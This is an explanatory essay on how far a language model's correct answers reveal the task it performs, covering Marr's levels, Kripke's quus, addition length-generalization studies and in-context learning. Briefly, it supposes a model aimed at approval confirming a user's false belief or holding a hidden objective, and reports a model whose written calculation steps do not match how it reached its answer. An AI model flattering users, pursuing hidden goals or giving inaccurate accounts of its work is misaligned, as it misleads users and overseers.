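# What a correct answer from a language model shows about the task it is performing

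## What "the task" can mean

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. Given the prompt "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", a capable model continues with "Tokyo". That is correct whether the person who typed the prompt wanted each country's capital or its largest city, because London, Seoul and Tokyo are both. If the prompt ended with "Australia:" instead of "Japan:", the two readings would have different answers, since Australia's capital is Canberra and its largest city is Sydney.

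Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, used this prompt while studying why a model's accuracy varies so much with the wording of a request. They classify it as a country-to-capital prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, they translated the output of certain components into vocabulary words and got "cities" and "towns". They got much the same words from "The capital city of Japan is", which is unambiguous. "Cities" is therefore a fair internal label for either reading of the prompt and can't be used to choose between them.

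Part of the difficulty is that "the task" can mean what the person wanted, what the person typed, or one of several things about the model. These can differ even when the answer is right. Telling them apart requires a few terms for how the models work.

### From prompt to answer

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows one common method splitting "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A sampling procedure picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

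P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the bar means "given". "Tokyo" is a continuation with a high probability after that last colon.

Most current models are transformers, the design that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes as dominant in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds something to the vectors it receives. In slightly simplified form, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives the update for the token at position i as:

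hᵢ ← hᵢ + attention(h₁, …, hᵢ), and then hᵢ ← hᵢ + MLP(hᵢ)

The vectors h at each layer are activations. Each layer has many parallel attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Any information about London or Seoul that affects the answer must therefore reach the end of the prompt through attention heads. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for each token, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes, and then turns the scores into probabilities.

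None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. England–London and Korea–Seoul are in-context examples, and doing a task from such examples with the weights fixed is called in-context learning. In training, developers first teach the model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), an output is scored only once it is complete. The reward for "Tokyo" is then a single number, which is the same whether the model was naming capitals or large cities.

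### Six things that can disagree

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended task | What the person making the request wants done | Name the capital |
| Specified task | The literal content of the prompt, dataset or reward, which may fit several intentions | Continue a list of two country–city pairs |
| Inferred task | The task the model settles on after processing the prompt, as far as its internal state encodes one | "Capital", "largest city", or something vaguer such as "well-known city" |
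| Function computed | The full mapping from every possible input to the model's output, including inputs nobody has tried | The output for Japan, for Australia, and for everything else anyone could put there |
| Mechanism | The internal steps from an input to the output | Perhaps retrieving facts about Japan and selecting a city |
| Objective | What the system's behaviour is directed at across situations, which may differ from the task it was given | Perhaps accuracy, perhaps the approval of whoever scores the answer |

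"What is the capital of Georgia?" is a complete question, but it doesn't specify which Georgia the asker means. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) lists ten answers to it, five naming Atlanta and five naming Tbilisi. All ten satisfy the specified task, but only five answer what a particular asker meant. Varied answers don't prove that there are two tasks, however. The same paper lists Rome, Italy and Europe as answers to "Where is the Colosseum?", and all three are true at once. *LHAW* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity like that of the Georgia question, where each reading has a complete answer, from underspecification, where the request lacks information needed to do the job. By that distinction, the Tokyo prompt is ambiguous.

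The examples in a prompt can easily fit more than one task. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses the pair "menu: menu", which fits both translation into French and plain copying, until "soldier: soldat" rules out copying. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) bases a test on the same principle. Each sentence has two features, such as an outdoor location and an animal, so a label on one sentence could refer to either.

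A model can infer the wrong task even when the prompt specifies the task clearly. When asked to name the producer of the Bluesmobile, a car made by Dodge, the model Yang and colleagues studied sometimes answered "The Blues Brothers", the film that features the car. They attribute such failures to an internal signal for the requested task that is too weak to override loose association. A model can also infer the intended task by luck when the prompt doesn't specify it, as when it settles on "capital" after the Tokyo prompt.

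There may be no neat inferred task to find, either, because a model's internals need not divide tasks where English has separate words. *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, a post about measuring how similar two tasks are to a model, defines a task by a dataset but warns that the dataset may not form a natural group for the model. The post treats this mismatch as plausibly the default.

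*LLMs as Function Approximators* (Schlangen, 2024) defines the function a model computes in terms of its prompt. A prompt consists of a task description in words, some example pairs, or both, plus a target item. If we hold everything fixed except the target x, the model's outputs define a function f̂(x). Schlangen contrasts this with f\*(x), the function that the prompt's author meant. The Tokyo prompt has two example pairs and no description in words. The model's answer shows that f̂(Japan) = f\*(Japan) = Tokyo, but f̂(Australia) could still be anything.

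A model can also identify the right task but compute the wrong function. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. There is no sign that GPT-4 mistook the request for a different one, and anyone who tested it only on lists of 30 letters would have concluded that it could count.

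The Australia test is harder to interpret once mechanism is considered. A model that answers "Sydney" may have been naming largest cities, or it may have been looking up capitals by the right steps but with a false entry for Australia. In the second case, the mechanism suits the task but the function is wrong at one point. A model could also compute the right function by an unsuitable mechanism. For example, it could match an atlas at every entry by picking the city most often mentioned alongside each country and correcting the failures with a memorised list of exceptions.

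Finally, a model can use the same sound steps in pursuit of different goals. It might retrieve capitals correctly because its behaviour is directed at accuracy in general, or because correct capitals tend to win approval. Both goals lead to the same answer on the Tokyo prompt, but they would lead to different answers for a user who insists that Australia's capital is Sydney and plainly wants to hear it confirmed. In the extreme case, a model has a hidden objective that its ordinary answers don't reveal. A model whose behaviour is directed at accuracy throughout may still use the shortcut of naming the most-mentioned city, and fail where the shortcut fails.

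### Marr's three levels

The distinction between a task and a mechanism is older than language models. David Marr (1982), a British neuroscientist who studied vision, argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents the input and output, and the procedure it uses to turn one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical hardware.

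Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. It computes addition, and it should add rather than multiply because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing. The order of the goods at the till makes no difference, nor does splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr claims that these expectations define addition, so one can work out what the register ought to compute without opening it. How it adds is a separate question, since it could work in decimal, carrying as schoolchildren do, or in binary. The hardware is a third question, since the same procedure can run on different materials. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as a machine made of transistors, and two engineers once ran a standard unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe on a machine made of wooden Tinkertoys.

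"Name the capital" belongs at the computational level because it specifies which city is right for each country but not how to find it. A mechanism belongs at the algorithmic level because it is a particular way of finding the answer. Marr held that the levels constrain each other only loosely, with a wide choice of algorithms for any one computation, which is why correct outputs are such weak evidence about mechanism. Mistakes are stronger evidence because, as he observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. He and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes largely on evidence of this kind, but kept their account of what the brain was computing.

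Language models don't fit the scheme perfectly. Ku and colleagues place research on individual components at the implementation level, alongside neuroscience, but concede that neural networks blur the line between implementation and algorithm. An explanation that traces steps through particular heads and layers belongs partly to both levels. The computational level also isn't always as clear as it is for a cash register. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of human language, whose goal some researchers take to be structuring thought and others communication.

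### Next-token prediction is a true description too

A language model predicts the next token, and this is a correct description of its input and output. Ku and colleagues put the training objective at the computational level because it is what people understand best about these systems. Someone could object that next-token prediction is the model's only task, so there is no need to distinguish between meanings of "task".

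The description also helps predict how well a model will do. The counting experiment comes from *Embers of Autoregression*, in which McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a model doing mathematics is best seen as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". They therefore expected it to do better on tasks and answers that are common in text, even where probability should not matter. GPT-4 could decode a message whose letters had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet, a popular cipher online. With a shift of 12, which is over a hundred times rarer, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

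Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when told to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, but when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so, as in the Tokyo example, 622.4 is the right answer to both "apply this formula" and "convert this temperature". The study covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and deliberately excluded the training that follows next-word prediction from its analysis, so it doesn't establish how strongly these traces persist in current models.

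*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) argues from that later training. It contrasts Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it as one, with WD-40, which people use as a lubricant although the manufacturer seems never to have reworked it for that. On this view, language models resemble Play-Doh because developers optimise them for answering questions and giving advice. The argument is persuasive if a model's function depends on its design history. But it doesn't establish what a trained model's behaviour is directed at, since developers can optimise for one thing and get another.

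Their other argument is that predicting tokens does not by itself explain what a model can do. A model trained on baseball questions and one trained on baking advice both predict tokens, so that fact cannot explain why the first can answer questions about pitchers but not about eggs. A far cruder program that looks only one word back and predicts the word that most often follows it is also a next-token predictor, but England and Korea would have no effect on its predictions.

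Skill at the training task is also different from skill at the tasks people care about. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people were consistently worse at predicting the next token than GPT-2-large, even though that model was too weak to give useful advice.

Much of the conflict goes away once we specify what the computational level describes. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that earlier work applied Marr's levels to the learning process, whereas researchers can now apply them to the trained model. "Predict the next token" describes what the initial phase of training optimises, and "name the capital" is a candidate description of what the trained model does with one prompt, so they can both be true. After reinforcement learning, the model still outputs next-token probabilities,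 but training no longer rewards it for matching the next token of an existing text, so "predict the next token" describes the format of the output more than its purpose.

Every reading of the Tokyo prompt involves next-token prediction, so that description does not distinguish between them. Three questions remain: which task the person asked for, which task the model performed, and what objective the performance serves. The person can usually say which task they asked for. The answer "Tokyo" is compatible with at least two tasks the model might have performed, and identifying which one it did requires testing other inputs or examining the model's internals. The objective concerns behaviour across situations, so it cannot be determined from a single prompt.

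## Why a correct answer fits many tasks

Suppose a test covers ten countries and ten city names, and a task is any rule that assigns one of the cities to each country. There are ten choices for each country, so there are 10¹⁰ possible rules. If a model answers for three of the countries, the other seven could each be assigned any of the ten cities, so 10⁷ rules (ten million) agree with all three answers. In general, there are m^n rules that assign one of m outputs to each of n inputs, and m^(n−k) of them agree with the answers for k of those inputs.

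If all three answers are correct, the correct rule is among the ten million that remain. Those rules are evenly split over the fourth country, with exactly a million giving each of the ten cities. Only a test of all ten countries leaves a single rule. Testing every input is easy with ten countries but impossible in practice for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of just ten tokens.

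Most of the surviving rules are absurd, such as one that gives the right city for England, Korea and Japan and "Lima" for every other country. That rule still fits all three answers, so the reason for rejecting it as a description of the model has to come from something other than those answers.

### Weighing one task against another

Probability theory separates what an answer contributes from what the observer already believed. For two candidate tasks A and B, Bayes' rule gives:

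P(A | answer) / P(B | answer) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(answer | A) / P(answer | B)]

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the answer. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the answer is under one task than under the other. The numbers below are hypothetical values for the capital/largest-city example.

| Answer | Probability if the task is "capital" | Probability if the task is "largest city" | Likelihood ratio |
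|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, for Japan | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Canberra, for Australia | 0.9 | 0.02 | 45 |
| Sydney, for Australia | 0.08 | 0.95 | about 1/12 |

The answer "Tokyo" leaves the odds unchanged, and so would correct answers for a hundred more countries whose capital is also their largest city. Those answers could show that the model has a lot of information about cities, but they wouldn't help to decide between the two tasks. "Canberra" multiplies the odds in favour of "capital" by 45. An observer who started at even odds would then be about 98% confident in "capital", and one who started at 9 to 1 in favour of "largest city" would favour "capital" by 5 to 1.

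The calculation compares only the tasks that someone has thought to include. "Name the capital" and "name the capital, but say Rio de Janeiro for Brazil" make "Canberra" equally probable, so that answer doesn't change the odds between them. Asking about Brazil would distinguish the two, but it wouldn't rule out tasks with an exception for some other country.

A simplicity prior deals with these rival tasks by giving each one a starting weight that shrinks as its description gets longer. A common version halves the weight for every extra bit. If stating the exception for Brazil takes 20 bits, the rule with the exception starts about a million times less probable than the rule without it. This is roughly why people feel justified in stopping after a few well-chosen tests.

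Preferring the simplest description of the task is an assumption about the system under test, and the tests themselves don't support it. Which description is simplest also depends on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some date and blue afterwards. Defining "grue" in English requires mentioning a date, while defining "green" doesn't. In a language whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date, green afterwards), the definition of "green" would need the date. Rules that are short in English aren't necessarily the ones that training makes easy for a model. GPT-4 is better at counting 30 letters than 29, which would be hard to predict from the length of the instruction "count the letters". Simplicity also can't decide between "capital" and "largest city", because they are about equally simple.

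### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke presented a more radical version of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later remarks on following rules. Imagine a woman who has only ever added numbers below 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He agrees that 125 is the sum, but suggests that by "+" she has always meant a different function, called quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition:

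x ⊕ y = x + y, if x, y < 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both plus and quus. The sceptic admits that his suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and he asks her to name that fact. It must determine that she meant plus rather than quus, and show why she *ought* to answer 125.

She might point to her method. Sider's two-page teaching handout, *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, lists adding in columns with carrying among the candidate facts. Kripke discusses the more basic method of counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which gives the same result as counting for every heap she has met so far. If she cites a further rule to explain what she means by "count", he can reinterpret that rule too.

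A more popular reply is that to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum when asked. A person can have this disposition even if nobody ever asks, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The sceptic answers that a person's dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. A quus-like function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits everything she is disposed to say. Adding "under ideal conditions" doesn't help, because nobody can tell what she would say with a hugely enlarged brain, and stipulating that she would carry out her intention to add assumes what is in dispute.

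Mistakes are also a problem for the view that a person's dispositions define what he means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes someone who consistently forgets to carry and gives 28 for 19 + 19. We would naturally say he is adding badly, but on this view he is computing some other function correctly. Kripke thought that nearly all the objections to the view come down to the difference between what a person will say, which a disposition describes, and what he should say, which a meaning is supposed to settle.

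Simon Blackburn defends the dispositional view by pointing out that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps a person's disposition to add extends in the same way to numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could sit on Alpha Centauri with its physical make-up unchanged, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to handle the enormous numbers. This seems a good reply for people, but it is less clear that it applies to software, since engineers can alter a program's memory or inputs and see what happens.

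David Lewis preferred what he called the naive answer, that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", so it is less eligible as a meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian sees no single notion of naturalness that could rank both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke and Crispin Wright raise a different objection to simplicity, that a speaker knows what she means by "+" without working out the simplest hypothesis about her own past behaviour. This objection concerns self-knowledge, so it has little force against someone studying a language model from outside, who has to infer what the model is doing. A preference for simpler hypotheses is a reasonable part of that inference, as long as the notion of simplicity suits the model.

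Kripke, in a solution he attributes to Wittgenstein, concedes that there is no such fact. People may still say that she means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and the community can correct her when they don't. Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are finite too, so its members could all be following the same quus-like rule. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies the appeal to shared practice to machines. It argues that matching the patterns of arithmetic isn't the same as following the rule of addition, which requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify a performance. That may be right about the word "following", but it doesn't help distinguish two models outside the practice that have both produced correct sums so far, when one will fail on the next sum and the other won't.

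The sceptic's claim is much stronger than the conclusion of the counting argument. He maintains that nothing settles which rule the woman meant, even if she has a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour. The counting argument shows only that the answers seen so far don't settle it, and more evidence can. For example, an observer who suspects that a model computes quus can test this by asking it for 68 + 57.

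We can accept the weaker claim about language models without the stronger one. If the weights and prompt format are fixed and the model always outputs its most probable token, its answer to 68 + 57 is determined even if nobody has run the prompt. The model therefore computes a definite function, even if we have seen few of its outputs. But the sceptic's problem returns when the model makes mistakes. Like the man who carries digits wrongly, it might be adding badly or doing a different task correctly, and we couldn't tell which even from a complete list of its outputs.

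### Addition beyond the trained length

Addition is a convenient test of this because longer numbers make the problem bigger without changing the rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, trained six language models on 50,000 sums each and then tested them on longer numbers. The training numbers had at most 6 digits for GPT-2 small, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, 15 for Llama-3.2-1B, 20 for Qwen3-0.6B and 30 for Lucie-7B, the largest of the six. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives some of the results.

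| Model and training | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, plain text | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, added number features | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |
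| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, added number features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

On numbers within the trained length, three plain-text models scored above 94%, and all six models scored 97.7% to 100% once they had extra help with numbers. Without that help, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M got 30% and 36%, so they don't fit Barman and colleagues' description of all the models as near ceiling. These two models' fall to zero on longer numbers is less informative, because they had not learned to add the short ones.

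The researchers tried six remedies, three of them on addition. For the smallest models, a special encoder replaced the text of each number, and a separate decoder wrote the answer from the units column upwards. This raised accuracy to between 58% and 59% with one or two extra digits, but accuracy stayed below 1.5% with three or four. For the larger models, the researchers kept the ordinary text, added numerical features to the vectors of the number tokens, and trained the model to track things like carries. They also gave Qwen3-0.6B an "Abacus-style" scaffold, which marks the column each digit belongs to.

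The paper tested the other three remedies on a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. One was to prompt the model to assume that the statement is true, scan from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on short and moderate sequences, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Another was to train small models to write out the running verdict after every number. The last was to change the mathematical function that weights information from different tokens. According to the paper, every remedy extended the range over which the models answered correctly, but none eliminated the drop in accuracy.

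Barman and colleagues lean toward the conclusion that the models had learned some quus-like rule that stops working beyond the trained length. They argue that a system with the real rule should carry on, or at worst get gradually less reliable as it reaches limits of memory or precision. The drop is too large to be explained by Lucie-7B adding column by column with a small, constant chance of a slip in each column. A slip rate that gave 98.6% accuracy within the trained length would still give about 97% at 31 or 32 digits, but the measured figure was 13.6%.

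But accuracy can also collapse suddenly when a model has the right rule and can't always execute it. A model might have a correct procedure for each column but no reliable way to find the thirty-first, because its training examples never had one. The Abacus result is some evidence for this. The scaffold shows which digits line up but contains no procedure for carrying, yet it raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 0% to 34% at three or four extra digits. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model also trained with the scaffold and may have learned a different procedure.

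This repeats the dispositionalist's appeal to ideal conditions, but here researchers can create some of those conditions. They can ease a suspected limit without teaching the model anything more about addition, then check whether it gets the longer sums right. If it does, it is reasonable to say that the model had the rule but couldn't fully apply it. If easing one suspected limit after another doesn't help, a different rule becomes the better explanation.

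One attempted fix made the last digit of the sum easy to access inside the model, but accuracy on longer numbers still collapsed. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, to find that digit just before the answer. The probe was right 12.7% of the time on plain Llama-3.2-1B, where guessing would give 10%, and 84.8% of the time after the training with number features. The researchers concede that their probes don't fully separate trouble with *representing* long numbers from trouble with *adding* them.

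In a further experiment, models had to add by following an explicit recursive rule and record the state of the calculation at every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its record was correct for only 24 of those. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote a zero into the running answer at every step, ended with a state that would return 100000, and then gave the correct answer, 96460. Across sums of all lengths, its recorded carries were right 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the same value. It evidently got most of its correct sums by some means other than the rule as it had written it out. It may still have been adding, but the correct sums are no evidence that it was adding in the way the prompt prescribed.

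These results don't establish the limit of what language models can add. The models trained on addition were small, the larger Qwen models ran with their extended "thinking" switched off, and none of them could use a calculator. Barman and colleagues accept that more supervision of the steps, or access to tools, might extend the range.

### Does it matter which task it is "really" doing?

If a machine gives the right sum whenever anyone needs one, it can seem meaningless to ask whether it is really adding. An online essay, *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, generalizes this into the "X-Y criterion", which says that if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which of them a machine is "really doing". Task X reduces to task Y if, for every machine A that does Y, there is a machine B that does X by interacting with A, and A and B together don't use much more time,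 energy or other resources than A uses to do Y.

The essay argues against remarks like "it isn't writing music, it's just predicting tokens". A phone running Google Maps displays pixels, not a road, but people say it finds the shortest route because they can use it to do so with little extra effort. Even the claim that a computer multiplies matrices depends on a convention for reading the physical state of a chip as numbers. So it is a double standard to accept that claim but deny on principle that a computer recognises dogs.

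This is a good answer to people who think that a lower-level description refutes a higher-level one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of mistake the "Redescription Fallacy" and attributes it to a habit of settling questions about neural networks by theory alone, when experiments on their behaviour and inner workings should guide the answer.

The definition of "reduces" is too loose, though, because it lets B perform the whole task without using A. A commenter on the essay pointed out that copying a poem would then reduce to writing one, since a copyist can copy from a book while the poet Rilke writes a new poem beside him. The essay's author replied that copying doesn't reduce to writing, because Rilke might be unable to copy an arbitrary poem that someone hands him. But the definition as written seems to permit the commenter's case. Likewise, "name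 the capital" reduces to "name the largest city", because B can look up the capital in an atlas and ignore A. Ruling out such cases would require restricting B to simple translation of A's inputs and outputs. The two geography tasks would then no longer reduce to each other, since getting from "Sydney" to "Canberra" requires separate information about Australia.

Another comment objects that exact mutual reduction is rare. When the reduction is only partial, two descriptions can agree on ordinary inputs while only one of them extrapolates correctly to unusual ones. A further comment gives the example of Godot, a game engine that reproduces the usual look of a lit scene using shortcuts that don't correspond to how light behaves. "It simulates light" is a fair description of Godot for ordinary scenes, but not for predicting how a room full of odd reflective and translucent materials would look.

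The author accepts that every such description fails under some conditions. A desktop computer doesn't multiply matrices in the sun's corona, and it can't add numbers with 10²⁰⁰ digits. When we say that it multiplies matrices, we mean under normal conditions, and "it writes music" can be qualified the same way. That is reasonable, but whether the description is true then depends mostly on which conditions count as normal. Nobody will ever need to add numbers with 10²⁰⁰ digits, but someone may need to add numbers with 31. If a user of Lucie-7B never goes beyond 30 digits, "addition" and "addition up to 30 digits" are interchangeable for that user, and there is no practical point in asking which one the model is doing. For a user with 31-digit numbers, it is the most important question about the model. The X-Y criterion is therefore a sensible rule for when to stop asking, which is once the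 rival tasks agree on every input that matters, but a few correct answers don't show that they do.

People also ask what a machine is really doing because they hope to infer something else about it. One commenter recalled that many people once thought a machine would need general strategic ability to play chess. Then programs came to play very well using methods that were useless outside chess. They really were playing chess, but their victories were not evidence of strategic skill in other fields.

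## How a model infers the task from its prompt

The prompt "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" contains no instruction, so a model has to infer from the examples what kind of text comes next. Training on next-token prediction gives it practice at this. For example, a short online biography tends to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation, and a model that picks up this pattern early will predict the rest of the page better.

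Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that in-context learning grows out of training on ordinary documents. In their example, GPT-3 is given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished line "Marie Curie was", and it assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Ordinary documents don't look like this prompt, but each line goes from a name to a nationality, as a biography does. On their account, the examples are evidence about a latent task, one that shapes the text without appearing in it.

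### Inference over latent tasks

For a list of separate tasks, the account comes down to one equation:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, query) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over every task the model learned in training, and the query is the last, unfinished item in the prompt. P(task | prompt) is the weight on a task given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the task's frequency in training multiplied by the probability of each example under that task.

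Suppose that the only tasks are "capital" and "largest city", and that "capital" starts with 70% of the weight because lists of capitals are more common in the training text. The probabilities of "Tokyo", "Canberra" and "Sydney" under each task are the same hypothetical ones as before. London and Seoul fit both tasks as well as Tokyo does. Like "Canberra", "Ankara" has a probability of 90% under "capital" but only 2% under "largest city", since Istanbul is Turkey's largest city. The table shows what this hypothetical model would do after each of three examples.

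| Last example in the prompt | Weight on "capital" | "Tokyo" for Japan | "Canberra" for Australia | "Sydney" for Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 95% | 64% | 34% |
| England: London | 70% | 95% | 64% | 34% |
| Korea: Seoul | 70% | 95% | 64% | 34% |
| Turkey: Ankara | 99% | 95% | 89% | 9% |

London and Seoul each multiply both weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights stays the same. Ankara changes 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, and 0.63 is 99% of the total. "Canberra" then has a probability of 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 89%. "Tokyo" has a probability of 95% in every row, so this model would probably get Japan right whether or not it had inferred a task.

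Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a predictor of this kind reaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows. The weight of a rival task relative to the true task changes by a factor of about exp(n × r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r stays below zero, this relative weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. Three examples like Ankara would cut it by a factor of about 91,000, but examples like London would leave it unchanged because their r is zero.

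Prompts also contain misleading evidence, because they join lines that don't belong together. In a biography, "German" might precede "physicist", but in the prompt it precedes "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof therefore requires the true task to be *distinguishable*, meaning that each example must provide more evidence for it over every other task than these unnatural joins can provide against it. Longer examples help meet this condition, because the inputs, as well as the answers, carry evidence about the task.

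To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five "concepts", each a different set of rules for which token tends to follow which. Small models trained on this text were better at in-context learning when the prompt contained more examples or longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, which left nothing to infer, and when the prompts came from concepts that weren't in the training text.

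Some evidence suggests that real models don't update in quite this way. The order of the examples wouldn't matter if they were independent pieces of evidence, but reordering the same four examples changed the accuracy of one of Xie and colleagues' own models by 10 to 40 points. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert prior beliefs, also cites work from that year in which models violated the *martingale property*, which requires a model's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more example. A model that violates this property isn't doing exact Bayesian inference on examples whose order is irrelevant. The equation is still a useful approximation of how examples favour one familiar task over another, but it doesn't explain how a model could do a task that didn't appear in its training.

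### Recognising a task and learning one

A model can use examples to recognise a task it already knows, as with capitals, or to learn a new rule from the pairs of inputs and outputs. One way to separate these uses is to assign the outputs at random. If a prompt labels film reviews "positive" and "negative" at random, the reviews and the two words still show that the task is sentiment classification, but the pairs no longer show how to do it.

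Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones. They tested this on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples per prompt. They used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters and scored each in two ways, so they count 12 models. The random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

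Even labels that were *always* wrong preserved most of the benefit of examples in some cases. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they preserved 97% of the benefit in multiple choice, but lowered performance by nearly 10% in classification. Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the ordinary scoring method, in which the model predicts the label from the input.

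Min and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the models did not rely on the pairing of inputs and labels. The result fits the latent-task account fairly well. Wrong labels are evidence against the task being sentiment classification, but a list of film reviews marked "positive" and "negative" would fit most other familiar tasks even worse.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, then added a condition that tests learning more directly. They compared three kinds of examples on 16 classification datasets:

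- Gold examples had the correct labels, so a model could both recognise the task and learn from the pairs.
- Random examples had labels drawn at random, which left only recognition.
- Abstract examples replaced the labels with meaningless symbols such as 0 and 1, used consistently within a prompt. The researchers drew a new assignment of symbols for each prompt and removed any wording that described the task, so the model had to learn from the pairs which symbol went with which class.

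Accuracy with random labels was above chance even in models with 350 million parameters, but it stayed roughly flat as model size or the number of examples increased. Accuracy with abstract labels started lower and rose steeply. With 32 examples, the largest models were much more accurate with abstract labels than with random ones. With only 16, two of the largest models, GPT-3 and OPT-66B, were as accurate with abstract labels as with gold labels.

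This result overturned the general conclusion that correct pairs barely matter. That conclusion did hold for smaller models and short prompts, where Pan and colleagues also found little difference between correct and random labels. Model size doesn't fully explain why the two studies differed, since both included the largest GPT-3. Min and colleagues tested that model on only six datasets, with 16 examples, while Pan and colleagues used 16 datasets and up to 32 examples. The finding that models can recognise a task from badly labelled examples still holds.

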